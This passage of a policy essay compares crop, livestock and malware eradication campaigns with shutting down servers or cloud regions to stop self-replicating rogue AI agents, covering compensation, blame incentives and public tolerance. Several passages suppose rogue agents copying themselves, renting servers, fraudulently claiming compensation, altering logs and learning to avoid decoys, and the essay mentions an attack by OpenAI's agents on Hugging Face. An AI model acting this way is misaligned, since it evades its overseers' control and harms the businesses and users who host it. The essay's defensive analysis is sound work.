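Citrus canker is harmless to people, but it blemishes fruit, makes it drop early and keeps it out of some export markets. Inspectors found it near Miami's airport in 1995 and began removing or severely cutting back all citrus within 125 feet of an infected tree. According to the Florida Fourth District Court of Appeal in *Florida Dept. of Agriculture & Consumer Services v. City of Pompana Beach*, that distance came from an Argentine study that did not cover cities. Researchers then tracked more than 19,000 trees in South Florida and found that only 30% to 41% of the infections that spread from a diseased tree were within 125 feet of it.

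In 2000 the state extended the radius to 1,900 feet. The new circle covered about 260 acres, 231 times the area of the old one. In Brevard County, the Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services counted 31 infected garden trees and 1,276 exposed ones, or about 41 exposed trees for each infected one.

Homeowners went to court early. According to the National Research Council's *Strategic Planning for the Florida Citrus Industry* (2010), a judge stopped the removal of exposed trees in 1998, and canker spread quickly during the moratorium that followed. The state eventually won the main argument when the Florida Supreme Court upheld the law in *Haire v. Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services* (2004), even though it condemned trees that "appear healthy".

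Hurricanes then scattered the bacteria across the state in 2004 and 2005. Officials estimated that the 1,900-foot rule would now require destroying another 168,000 to 220,000 acres of commercial citrus. Growers had backed the programme, but Marty McKenna, who headed their largest organisation, said eradication had become more of a threat to the industry than canker. The US Department of Agriculture ended the practice on January 10, 2006, according to APHIS, its animal and plant health agency. By then the campaign had cost more than $1 billion, and crews had cut down over 865,000 residential trees, as the Los Angeles Times' *Homeowners lose round against Florida in citrus canker fight* (2012) reports.

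In The Produce News' *USDA abandons canker plan*, Florida's agriculture commissioner, Charles Bronson, blamed the programme's failure on legal delays and the hurricanes. The National Research Council also lists the lawsuits among the causes, along with staff shortages and poor public relations. But Florida Trend reports that Tim Gottwald, the scientist whose research produced the 1,900-foot radius, had already decided that canker was too widespread to wipe out. The industry obtained $175 million in government money to try anyway. If Gottwald was right, faster courts after 2000 would not have saved the programme, although the 1998 moratorium may be one reason it was too late. Canker had reached entrenchment, meaning that removing it would have required more than even the programme's supporters would accept.

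### Denmark's mink and Canada's ostriches

Denmark acted much faster but without legal authority. It began culling mink in September 2020, after a new variant of the Covid-19 virus, Cluster 5, appeared on fur farms and raised fears that vaccines would work less well. On November 4 the government extended the cull to all of the country's roughly 17 million mink, including healthy herds far from any outbreak, and two days later it announced that it had no legal power to order this.

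The food minister, Mogens Jensen, left office that month. In June 2022 a commission of inquiry found that killing all the country's mink had no legal justification. Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen survived the scandal and was still in office in 2026. Mink farmers, who had produced about 40% of the world's pelts, fared worse, because a court ruling after the cull could not restore their breeding stock.

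Canadian courts upheld a cull of ostriches, but the process took ten months. On December 31, 2024, a laboratory detected H5 bird flu at Universal Ostrich Farm in British Columbia, and the Canadian Food Inspection Agency ordered the owners to destroy the flock. About 69 birds died by the end of January. The owners argued that the survivors were valuable for research and that quarantine would be enough. They lost in May 2025 and again in August, but judges repeatedly suspended the order while the case continued. The Supreme Court refused to hear a final appeal on November 6, and marksmen began shooting the ostriches that evening, killing 314 in total.

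The dispute drew in the American politicians Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Mehmet Oz, who offered the birds sanctuary and research money. Opponents jammed the agency's phone lines with false requests and threatened businesses that they thought were helping with the cull. The agency said it had to protect a $6.8 billion poultry industry, but the public could see a few hundred ostriches more easily than the outbreaks that the cull might prevent.

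During the wait, the agency could at least monitor the birds and limit their contact with wild ones. A rogue AI population that doubled every 10 days would double 31 times in the 310 days between the order and the cull, unless it ran out of money or machines first. Emergency powers for AI would therefore need a clear legal basis, which Denmark lacked, and a faster route through the courts than Canada had.

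### What owners objected to

The most common objection was that the hosts being destroyed looked healthy. Before anyone cut down an uninfected tree, Florida homeowners wanted evidence that it could spread canker. John Haire, who took the state to its Supreme Court, kept 10 trees inside a cutting zone and said they stayed free of canker, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Florida to pay $11.5 million for cutting citrus trees*. Neighbours would remember those trees even though they prove little, since most trees in a zone that large may have escaped anyway, and removing the trees around them may have helped.

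Owners' attachment to their trees made the destruction harder to accept. Florida Trend describes crews chopping down trees that families had planted to commemorate births. The law also allowed inspectors to obtain search warrants covering a whole county, according to Reason, so homeowners could lose the right to keep strangers out of their gardens as well as their trees. A company is probably not attached to a rented server in this way, but it might feel more strongly about years of customer records, and someone might be deeply attached to an AI companion.

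Some people who lost trees still supported the policy. Sidney Tough, who lost 54, told the Miami Herald (*Too little, too late for treeless citrus lovers*) that the government was wrong to stop the cutting: "When you've got a problem, you've got to get rid of it." Others accepted the cutting but objected to how the state treated them afterwards, mainly over money.

### Whether compensation buys cooperation

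Florida law set payment at $55 for each residential citrus tree the state destroyed, according to the Florida Senate. After a 2014 trial in Orange County, the judgment valued each tree at $344. Homeowners elsewhere who won in court still had to ask the legislature for the money. WUSF's *Thousands Of Florida Homeowners Will Be Paid For Lost Trees* (2018) reports that the governor vetoed more than $37 million in payments in 2017 but approved over $52 million the next year. Orange County's homeowners waited 16 years. By then, interest and fees had raised their payment to $700 a tree, according to Schneider's *Owners to get $42 million for citrus trees Florida destroyed*.

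Prompt payment might have avoided some of this. Stroh, a homeowner, told WGCU (2017) that residents understood the need to control the disease and had not resisted the cutting: "What we fought was the compensation due." But money would not have satisfied everyone. In The Christian Science Monitor's *In Florida, a bitter fight over cutting down orange trees*, Haire called a backyard grapefruit tree "irreplaceable" and valued it at $5,000. Commercial growers, whom the federal government did compensate, supported the programme for years, but they also had the most to gain from getting rid of canker, so Florida's experience doesn't show how much cooperation the payments bought.

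Compensation also affects whether owners report an infection at all. Suppose a host is worth V to its owner, and inspectors have a probability q of finding an infection that the owner hides. If they find it, they destroy the host without payment and impose a fine F. An owner who cares only about money will report the infection if the compensation P satisfies:

P ≥ (1 − q) × V − q × F

For a server worth $10,000, with q at 50% and a fine of $2,000, the payment has to be at least $4,000. Larger fines or better inspections would lower that figure. In the ostrich case, Canada fined the farm $10,000 for failing to report the outbreak, which the agency had learned about from an anonymous tip.

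Paying too much creates the opposite problem, because an owner could profit from letting an agent in if the payment exceeded $10,000. Even a smaller payment gives a company less reason to install security updates, so a government might reduce compensation for owners who ignored a known flaw. Rogue agents might also claim compensation for accounts they had opened under invented business names, then spend the money on more servers.

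Compensation also affects officials' incentives. Florida's legislature complained, in a finding published by the state Senate, that a 1988 court decision on compensation had put the state in "a difficult financial and regulatory position" for future eradication programmes. Having to pay compensation makes officials take the loss of healthy hosts seriously, but it may also make them wait until an outbreak is too large to stop cheaply.

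### The replacement servers for DNSChanger

Another way to reduce resistance is to keep the victims' services running. The best computing example is DNSChanger. This malware infected about 4 million computers in more than 100 countries starting in 2007, according to FBI figures in CircleID's *Mega International DNS Malware Operation Dismantled, Reports FBI*. It changed the settings that tell a computer where to look up domain names, sending lookups to servers controlled by criminals, who could then redirect people to fraudulent websites.

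In November 2011, police arrested the suspected ringleaders and the FBI seized the servers. Switching the servers off would have left infected computers unable to find websites. IEEE Spectrum's *Will You Lose Your Internet Connection on the 9th of July?* reports that a plan for a quick shutdown might have disconnected some four million people. Instead, a court allowed a nonprofit, the Internet Systems Consortium, to run legitimate replacement servers. The consortium's founder, Paul Vixie, describes in CircleID's *DNS Changer* spending a night in New York moving victims to the replacements before the FBI took the criminals' equipment away.

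The court order gave the responders about four months to clean up the infected computers, which was not enough. Many owners had to reinstall Windows, and the malware had also changed the settings on home routers. Because their internet still worked, most people saw no reason to bother. Hundreds of thousands of victims still relied on the replacement servers in March 2012, so a judge extended the deadline to July 9.

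M3AAWG (2013), an industry group that fights online abuse, reported a Georgia Tech study that found phone calls, notices on bills and redirection to a warning page among the most effective ways to warn users. Even so, 210,851 internet addresses still showed signs of infection the day before the cutoff, down from around 300,000 in mid-June, according to Scientific American's *"Doomsday Virus" Fizzles Out, Thanks to Internet Providers*. Few people lost their connection when the servers shut down, partly because AT&T and Verizon had set up substitutes for their own customers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *DNSChanger cutoff is more whimper than bang*.

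Several readers who commented on Vixie's article thought the authorities had been too gentle. They wanted a short warning followed by a cutoff, because many people fix a computer only when it stops working. Vixie sympathized with the victims but opposed making the replacements permanent, and wrote that society was "much better at strategies for coping" than at fixing the problem. The history of the Conficker worm, which appeared in 2008, supported that view. More than three years later, estimates of the number of machines still infected ranged from nearly 3 million (Krebs on Security, 2012) to 6 million (Vixie).

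The eight-month delay was tolerable because the criminals could no longer misdirect anyone once honest servers answered the lookups, although the infected computers remained vulnerable to other malware. A rogue agent, by contrast, does its own work on the machine it occupies, and could use eight months to earn money and copy itself. A hosting company could still use a similar approach by moving an innocent customer's website to a clean server and then shutting down the old one, which would deprive the agent of its host with little disruption to the customer.

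### What a healthy host means for rogue AI

A clean server on the same company network is the closest match to a neighbouring farm. If an agent breaks into one machine, responders might shut down others that accept the same passwords before finding any sign that the agent has entered them. Closing another customer's account at the same cloud provider is harder to justify, because providers keep customers' systems separate and an agent would usually need a stolen password or a software flaw to cross between them.

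An uninfected copy of an AI model can behave like a rogue one without any contact between them, because both have the same weights and may share a fault. Responders may therefore have to stop every copy, as OpenAI did with one model family after the Hugging Face attack.

Distance is also a poor guide to which machines are at risk, because an agent can hack a computer on another continent as easily as one in the next room. When Cunniffe and colleagues tested a disease that occasionally made long jumps, they found local culling much less reliable. At one fairly low infection rate, no culling radius could keep the risk of losing a fifth of the trees below 10%. Responders would do better to follow connections between machines, such as shared passwords, payments or unpatched software. *Risk‐based management of invading plant disease* makes a similar case for plants, calling the removal of everything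 within a set distance "rather unsophisticated". Computer logs can make connections easier to trace than they are on a farm, provided the agent hasn't altered the logs.

The comparison fails most clearly in that an engineer can wipe a server and reload it from a backup, while nobody can restore a culled ostrich. If taking a clean machine offline does only a twentieth of the harm of losing one to an agent, pre-emptive action in the earlier example becomes worthwhile once R passes about 0.33, instead of 0.9. Responders could then justify shutting down clean machines even in an outbreak that would eventually have died out by itself.

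Part of the benefit of Britain's cull came from leaving fewer farms for the virus to infect, but a restored server can immediately be hacked again, and its backup may contain the agent. Engineers would first have to fix the flaw the agent used, which is more like vaccination. Tildesley and colleagues found that if farmers can vaccinate, also culling animals on neighbouring farms tends to increase the number of farms lost. If a security update is ready, wiping uninfected machines could likewise add disruption for little benefit.

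Wiping also destroys evidence of how the agent got in, and a small business without a recent backup could lose its records for good. A provider that suspends an account could avoid both problems by pausing the machine and keeping its disk. The ostrich farm's owners asked for quarantine, but live birds still need food and water and can still infect people or wildlife, whereas a paused server can't infect anything while its owner contests the decision.

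## Visible costs and harms that never happen

British farmers who lost healthy animals in the 2001 foot-and-mouth cull knew what the government had taken from them, but farmers whose herds survived could not tell whether the cull had saved their animals or the virus would have missed them anyway. A drastic measure against rogue AI would create the same asymmetry. If a provider suspends accounts to stop a rogue agent, a shopkeeper who wrongly loses an account can complain to a newspaper, but one whom the agent would otherwise have robbed the next month won't know that the suspensions helped.

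### Why an official may wait

Suppose an official has to decide whether to shut down a cloud region where rogue agents may be spreading. The reports may be right or they may be a false alarm, so there are four possible outcomes:

| | Threat is real | Threat is not real |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | The shutdown does collateral damage and prevents a larger harm that nobody sees | The shutdown does the same collateral damage and prevents nothing |
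| **Wait** | The agents do the larger harm, and everybody sees it | Nothing happens |

A shutdown that prevented harm looks the same to the public as one that was unnecessary, so an official who was right to act faces the same angry businesses as one who panicked. If the shutdown only partly works, the public sees damage from both the shutdown and the rogue AI agents, and may conclude that acting made things worse.

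Let p be the probability that the threat is real, L the harm the agents would do, and C the collateral cost of the shutdown. If the shutdown would prevent all of L, acting does less expected harm than waiting when:

p × L > C

The official's own interests may be different. Suppose the public blames officials less for a dollar of harm they failed to prevent than for a dollar of harm they caused, and call the ratio w. An official who wants to avoid blame will act only when:

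w × p × L > C

If the shutdown would cost $1 billion and there is a 10% chance that the agents would otherwise do $20 billion of harm, waiting costs $2 billion on average, so acting is clearly better. But if w is 0.4, the official counts that $2 billion as $0.8 billion and waits. The official would not act until the probability passed 12.5%, even though society would gain from a shutdown at any probability above 5%.

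Several things could make w low. An official who waited can say that nobody could have known, or blame the company that built the agents. Officials can lose their jobs only once, so a $20 billion disaster may not be much worse for them personally than a $2 billion one.

### What voters reward

The best-known evidence that voters give little credit for prevention comes from American natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that voters reward the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness, such as flood defences. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage.

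They combined county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of federal spending and disaster damage in each county. They compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for national swings, so permanent differences between counties could not explain the results. When relief spending in the three years before an election rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points in that county, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no significant effect.

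Federal spending followed the same pattern. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, about 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparedness. The delay in preparedness benefits doesn't fully explain this gap, because about half of the $15 in benefits arrives within one four-year election cycle.

The study is weaker evidence about invisible benefits than it first appears. Healy and Malhotra also found that relief won votes only when the government paid it directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops. Spending on shared needs such as clearing debris won none, although people could see the results. Voters may simply reward money they receive themselves. Preparedness programmes rarely paid individuals, and the estimate for those that did is too imprecise to show whether voters rewarded the payments.

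If support depends on personal payments, a government that shut down a cloud region might gain more of it by quickly compensating the businesses it disrupted than by describing the attacks it prevented. But explanations may help too. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) summarises later research in which people opposed preparedness spending mainly because they lacked information about the advantages of preparedness, rather than experience with disasters.

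### Blame for acting and for failing to act

Psychologists have studied a closely related tendency called omission bias, in which people judge harm caused by action more harshly than equal harm caused by inaction. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in 10,000 unvaccinated children, and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but could itself kill some children. Many participants refused the vaccine unless its risk was far below that of the disease. Among these participants, the average acceptable risk was about 5 deaths in 10,000, half the risk of not vaccinating. Participants were also reluctant when they imagined setting policy for a large number of children.

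Connolly and Reb disputed this result in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decisions* (2003). They argued that the way the experiments asked about acceptable risk had exaggerated the bias, and they found little sign of it when they asked different questions.

The evidence about blame is stronger. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated a classic experiment with 313 people and again found that they judged harmful actions as more immoral than harmful omissions, a moderate difference of just under half a standard deviation. Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022) combined 21 samples and found a similar average effect, though with a wide margin of error and some signs that journals had favoured positive results. The effect was larger for judgments of morality and blame than for people's own decisions.

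That difference matters because the official in the example worries about other people's blame. But the participants judged short fictional stories, often about private individuals, and the public may be less forgiving of inaction by someone whose job is to prevent the harm.

### The 1976 swine flu campaign

The American swine flu campaign shows what can happen to officials who act early. In early 1976, a new flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. Scientists thought it resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. Vaccinations began in October and reached more than 40 million people in about ten weeks.

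The government suspended the campaign in December after some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis and occasionally death. Later studies estimated the added risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which implies several hundred cases. The pandemic never came, and David Sencer, who directed the Centers for Disease Control, lost his job.

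This is an unusual case because we can tell that the precaution did not prevent the disaster. The virus had not spread beyond Fort Dix in the eight months before the first vaccinations, so the vaccine cannot be why it disappeared. Officials in March could not have known that the virus would not spread. They faced a plausible threat, a vaccine would take months to produce, and the memory of 1918 made inaction look politically dangerous in an election year. In the terms of the earlier example, w was probably well above 0.4.

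In *The Swine Flu Affair*, a review for the US health secretary, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) criticised officials for treating making the vaccine and using it as a single decision. The government could have stockpiled the vaccine and waited for another outbreak. Similarly, a government could prepare a shutdown order, test the switches and agree on what evidence would trigger the order before disrupting anybody. But preparation helps only if there is time to act after the warning, and software could copy itself across a country in minutes, whereas a flu virus takes weeks to cross one.

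### The year 2000 repairs

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide on finding and fixing the problem. Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or were largely a waste.

Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K Scare*, made the sceptical case by noting that countries and small businesses that had done little to prepare had hardly any more trouble than those that had spent heavily. This is much better evidence than the quiet new year alone because it compares those that took the precaution with those that mostly didn't.

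However, the comparison isn't entirely fair, because countries that spent less were often less reliant on old computer systems. They could buy software that foreign suppliers had already corrected, so they got some of the benefit of American repairs without paying for them. Faults also did harm where repairs were missing or inadequate. In 2000, a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated women's ages, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome.

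Repairs to critical systems were probably worthwhile, but many organisations could probably have left less important programs until they failed. Engineers could check whether a particular program needed repair by running an unrepaired copy with the clock set forward. Nobody can rerun an outbreak of rogue AI in this way, because the agents' behaviour would depend on what they learned and how people responded.

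### The PHP emergency of October 2026

A similar dispute remains over a recent emergency involving PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. On October 21, 2026, its maintainers released urgent fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that researchers had used AI to develop working attacks and that the biggest hosting companies received fixes before the public did.

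Britain's cyber agency advised organisations to consider taking systems offline if they couldn't update them (Heaton, 2026, *Your website probably runs PHP. Get it patched today*). The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation (which runs Wikipedia) and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Japanese banks and airlines took services offline, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026).

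The expected mass break-ins did not happen. Attackers made millions of attempts within a day, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no widespread exploitation by October 26. In December, Irei's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) asked whether the affair had been a real emergency or mass hysteria.

The fear was reasonable at the time. In July, attackers had begun using a flaw in WordPress, the popular website software, about 90 minutes after its developers released a fix, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). On April 30, about 44,000 internet addresses had shown signs of a break-in through an earlier flaw in cPanel, a tool for managing web servers (webhosting.today, 2026).

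Whittaker attributes the quiet outcome partly to the early distribution of fixes and partly to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. In *I want my Wednesday back*, Luitjes (2026), a freelance developer, explains that the best public attack code needed four consecutive requests to reach the same one of a server's many worker processes, and that the attacker had to know or guess the exact PHP version. Luitjes estimated that attacking a moderately busy site could take several days and would probably alert its owner.

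The absence of mass break-ins can't settle whether the precautions prevented them, because a quiet month was likely either way. Suppose it had a 90% chance if the precautions stopped a real wave of attacks, and a 95% chance if the flaws were too hard to exploit on a large scale. Someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely would still put the first at about 49% afterwards.

Sites that took no precautions are more informative. Whittaker notes that much of the internet was still vulnerable at the end of October. If the fixes and closures had been the main protection, attackers should have broken into many of these sites. There were no reports of widespread break-ins, which suggests that the difficulty of the attack mattered more. This is not conclusive, because victims may not have noticed break-ins, and attackers may have lost interest once the largest hosts were safe.

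The case for closing sites is weaker than the case for updating them. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) found on October 26 that no public attack code worked reliably on a standard PHP installation, so most sites could probably have stayed online for the few hours needed to install the update. But the people who closed them did not know that. Constantin reports that one security team built a working attack in less than a day, and an official at Germany's cyber agency said the agency had expected attackers to move much faster.

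Some attackers did succeed. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes a security company's claim that a suspected Chinese group had breached servers affiliated with the US government. A short closure may have been sensible for organisations that skilled attackers were likely to target, even though most sites didn't need one.

Luitjes accepted that the flaws were serious but objected to security vendors who had told everyone to update within 15 minutes. Sanabria, a security analyst, hoped the hype had at least helped staff get support for urgent updates. If it did, the exaggeration had a benefit, but that benefit and the attacks it may have prevented are both hard to count.

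### When officials do too much

Officials can also be too quick to act. After a frightening event, the public may blame them more for missing the next one than for anything they do to prevent it. If w rose to 3 in the earlier example, the official would shut down the cloud region once the threat had a 1.7% chance of being real, even though the shutdown would do more harm than good at any probability below 5%.

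Fear of one threat can also draw money away from others. Healy and Malhotra found that federal spending on natural disaster preparedness fell from $1.59 per person before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election. Including new grants for firefighters, which were mostly a response to the September 11 attacks, raised the 2004 total to $3.55. The grants may have been worthwhile, but officials were willing to spend on prevention when a recent attack had made the danger vivid.

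Overreaction is hard to expose because an official can always say that things would have been worse without the intervention. After a shutdown, the official can claim success if rogue agents disappear, or say that they would have multiplied faster if they multiply anyway. Denmark could have defended its mink cull the same way whether or not the new virus variant was dangerous. Such a claim is sometimes true, but it deserves little weight unless somebody has found a way to check it.

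### Measuring harm that didn't happen

The most direct check is to leave a comparison group unsuspended. A cloud provider could take 2,000 accounts that its detector flags as borderline, suspend a random 1,000 and closely watch the rest. If 20 of the watched accounts turned out to be rogue, the provider could estimate that it had suspended about 20 rogue accounts and 980 innocent ones. Random choice matters because the provider would otherwise probably suspend the more suspicious accounts.

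This comparison works less well against agents that copy themselves. An agent in the comparison group could attack customers in the suspended group, or open accounts elsewhere that nobody was counting. Providers could reduce the problem by cutting the comparison group's accounts off from sensitive systems. But they would still be deliberately leaving some agents running, which would be hard to defend if one did serious damage.

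A staggered rollout leaves no one permanently unprotected. The authorities could choose at random which of two regions gets a measure on Monday and which gets it on Thursday, and compare the two regions during the days between. The approach suits measures that the authorities can't apply everywhere at once anyway.

Displacement can make such a comparison misleading. Suppose two regions each have 1,000 rogue agents, and a measure in the first eliminates 300 and drives another 300 into the second. The first region now has 400 agents and the second has 1,300. The gap of 900 makes the measure look three times as effective as it was, since only 300 agents are gone. The authorities would need to count agents across both regions, and ideally elsewhere too.

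Decoy systems can help with that count. A decoy is a computer with no real users that its owner leaves open to attack and watches. During the PHP emergency, decoys showed what was happening to servers without the update. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) had recorded 209,276 attempted attacks by October 28 but only two confirmed successes, both by the same attacker. SC Media UK reports that a researcher at the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoys that he had deliberately made easy to attack. These results show that the danger was real but attackers could not yet break in reliably.

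Decoys can miss attacks on carefully chosen targets. The suspected Chinese group had tailored its attack to one company's firewall, so ordinary decoy web servers might never have recorded it. Rogue agents might also learn to recognise decoys and avoid them. Fewer agents would then reach the decoys, and the authorities could mistake this drop for a successful shutdown.

Another safeguard is to record forecasts before the outcome is known. PwnDefend's *How likely is successful mass exploitation of PHP2SHELL?* (2026), a blog post from the day of the PHP release, called the situation a high alert but not yet one of active exploitation. A forecast is easier to check if it gives a number, such as a 30% chance that attackers will break into more than 10,000 sites within a week if the sites stay online. A common way to score it is:

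score = (forecast − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an agency warned of break-ins that never came, a 30% forecast would score 0.09 and a 90% forecast would score 0.81. One result is weak evidence about a forecaster, but the average over 50 alarms would show whether an agency routinely exaggerates.

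Once the sites close, nobody can observe what would have happened had they stayed online, so forecasts of the damage cannot be fully tested. Sites that ignore the advice provide only a partial check, since their owners may be careless in other ways too. But a recorded forecast can show whether a decision was reasonable given what was known. An official who wrote down a 10% chance of $20 billion in damage before ordering a $1 billion shutdown would have a defence even if the threat turned out to be false. If publishing the estimate would warn the agents, the official could give it to an independent auditor and release it after the emergency.

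## How much disruption the public would accept

An official who can justify a shutdown still needs the public to put up with it. Large majorities of Americans want more caution about AI, but pollsters have mostly asked about slowing down the companies that develop it. Most people would barely notice such a slowdown, but they would notice if a shutdown took away a service they use every day.

### What the 2026 polls asked

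Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults, found that 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. The survey was published on September 30, after public warnings about rogue AI agents, and its 86% figure is the most quoted on this topic.

Quinnipiac also offered respondents four options for the pace of AI development. Of those polled, 30% chose stopping work on powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down, so 77% wanted at least a slowdown. Even a halt to development could leave today's chatbots and coding agents running.

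CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026) also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Most also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Fortune, 2026).

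AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, comes closest of these polls to asking about a shutdown. It reports that voters of both parties and all ages wanted companies to build the most powerful systems only if people could shut them down. The institute favours regulation, so its framing of the questions calls for some caution. People who want every AI system to have an off switch might also still object if a government used one during working hours.

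These opinions also seem to respond slowly to events. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% of adults held that view in February, almost the same share as in the AP-NORC poll seven months later. OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face between the two polls. The comparison is rough because Pew separately counted the 16% who were unsure. Still, there is no sign that the attack caused a surge of alarm. Rogue agents also aren't most people's main worry about AI. When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous agents.

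No published poll appears to have asked Americans what they would give up to stop a rogue AI population, such as a week of online banking or a month of cloud storage. Economists have come closer by asking how much money people would want in return for losing a service. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (2019), Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers estimated that the median American would need $17,530 (about $48 a day) to give up search engines for a year and $8,414 (about $23 a day) to give up email.

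Those prices are a poor guide to a shutdown because they apply to one person losing the service while everyone else keeps it. Someone without a search engine can ask a colleague to look something up, but not if the colleague has lost it too. For social media, the prices could instead overstate the loss, since a site is worth less to each user once their friends have gone. The participants also had no reason to think that giving up the service would protect anybody.

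### Opposition to data centres

Americans have been much more willing to act on their dislike of data centres. On November 3, 2026, voters sided against them in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in 10 states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

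Polls point the same way but disagree about the size of the opposition:

| Survey | When | Opposed to a data centre nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March 2026 | about 70% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | 49% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | 61% |
| Milltown | Published June 2026 | 34% |

The Gallup figure comes from the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026), which also reports that only 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area. The lowest figure is from Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). In that poll, slightly more people would support a data centre near their home (38%) than would oppose one, yet 49% backed a temporary ban on building new ones.

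Voters' hostility to new data centres does not show that they would accept shutting down existing ones, because the two affect people differently. Opponents of new data centres complain of utility bills, water use and air pollution, which fall on the neighbours, while most of the benefits go elsewhere. Shutting down an existing data centre would spare its neighbours some of these problems, but its users could lose their payroll, medical records or online shop. Those users may include people in other states who oppose data centres near their own homes.

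The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) offers some support for this distinction. In its summer survey of 1,320 adult citizens, 60% of heavy AI users opposed local data centres, as did 64% of people who had not used AI in the past month. The two groups differed much more on AI itself, which 29% of heavy users and 54% of non-users expected to harm the country. Heavy users should have been far less opposed to data centres than non-users if opposing one meant being ready to do without AI.

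Many people also like what AI does for them but dislike its wider effects. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October poll in which 57% called AI bad for society but 50% called it good for them personally. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI. Since they use it anyway, we cannot infer from their worry whether they would accept losing it.

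Some evidence suggests, however, that a shutdown that seemed to punish AI companies might be popular at first. Researchers at the University of Virginia ran a randomised experiment comparing data centres with warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants. People weighed the pros and cons of the other facilities, but the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that they treated a proposed data centre as a judgment on the whole AI industry. Support for the shutdown would probably fade as people learned which of their own services had stopped.

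Opposition to data centres also depends on the rules attached to them. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 57% of likely voters opposed a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, but opposition fell to 38% when safety guardrails were attached (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, 2026). The guardrails would not have reduced water use or noise. People may accept local disruption more readily if they get some protection in return, though these voters were only answering a survey question and risked nothing by answering.

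### What people accepted during the pandemic

COVID-19 restrictions are the best large-scale evidence on what people will tolerate. In *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (2023), Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues analysed surveys from 15 countries on how far people would trade rights and freedoms for better public health. Many were willing to give up a good deal. People who worried more about their health were more willing, and this link held steady as the pandemic went on.

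Overall willingness to accept restrictions declined gradually and then levelled off. It was lower among economically disadvantaged people, perhaps because they expected to lose more or had more reason to fear how officials would use new powers. New information could change people's minds, which suggests that their views on these trade-offs were not matters of fixed principle.

People's behaviour may differ from what they say about rights. In *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours and hypothesized pandemic fatigue* (2021), Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues tracked reported behaviour in 14 countries between March and December 2020. Over time, people kept their distance less but wore masks more. The decline in distancing was fairly small and slowed towards the end.

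The difference probably arises because distancing means giving something up every day, whereas wearing a mask is a small burden that becomes a habit. Measures against rogue AI could divide similarly. An extra identity check at login is a nuisance that people might soon stop noticing. But a shop that can't take online orders keeps losing money, and its owner is unlikely to get used to that.

The pandemic differs from a rogue AI outbreak in two ways. First, COVID-19 was killing people whom the public knew or saw on the news, and governments published daily counts. A rogue population that mostly stole money and rented servers would be much harder to see. Second, pandemic restrictions needed millions of people to cooperate, so researchers could measure fatigue by tracking compliance. A data centre shutdown doesn't need the public's cooperation. People who grew tired of drastic measures would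 instead complain to politicians, sue, protest or, if the measure was an internet block, try to get round it with a VPN.

### Nepal's social media ban

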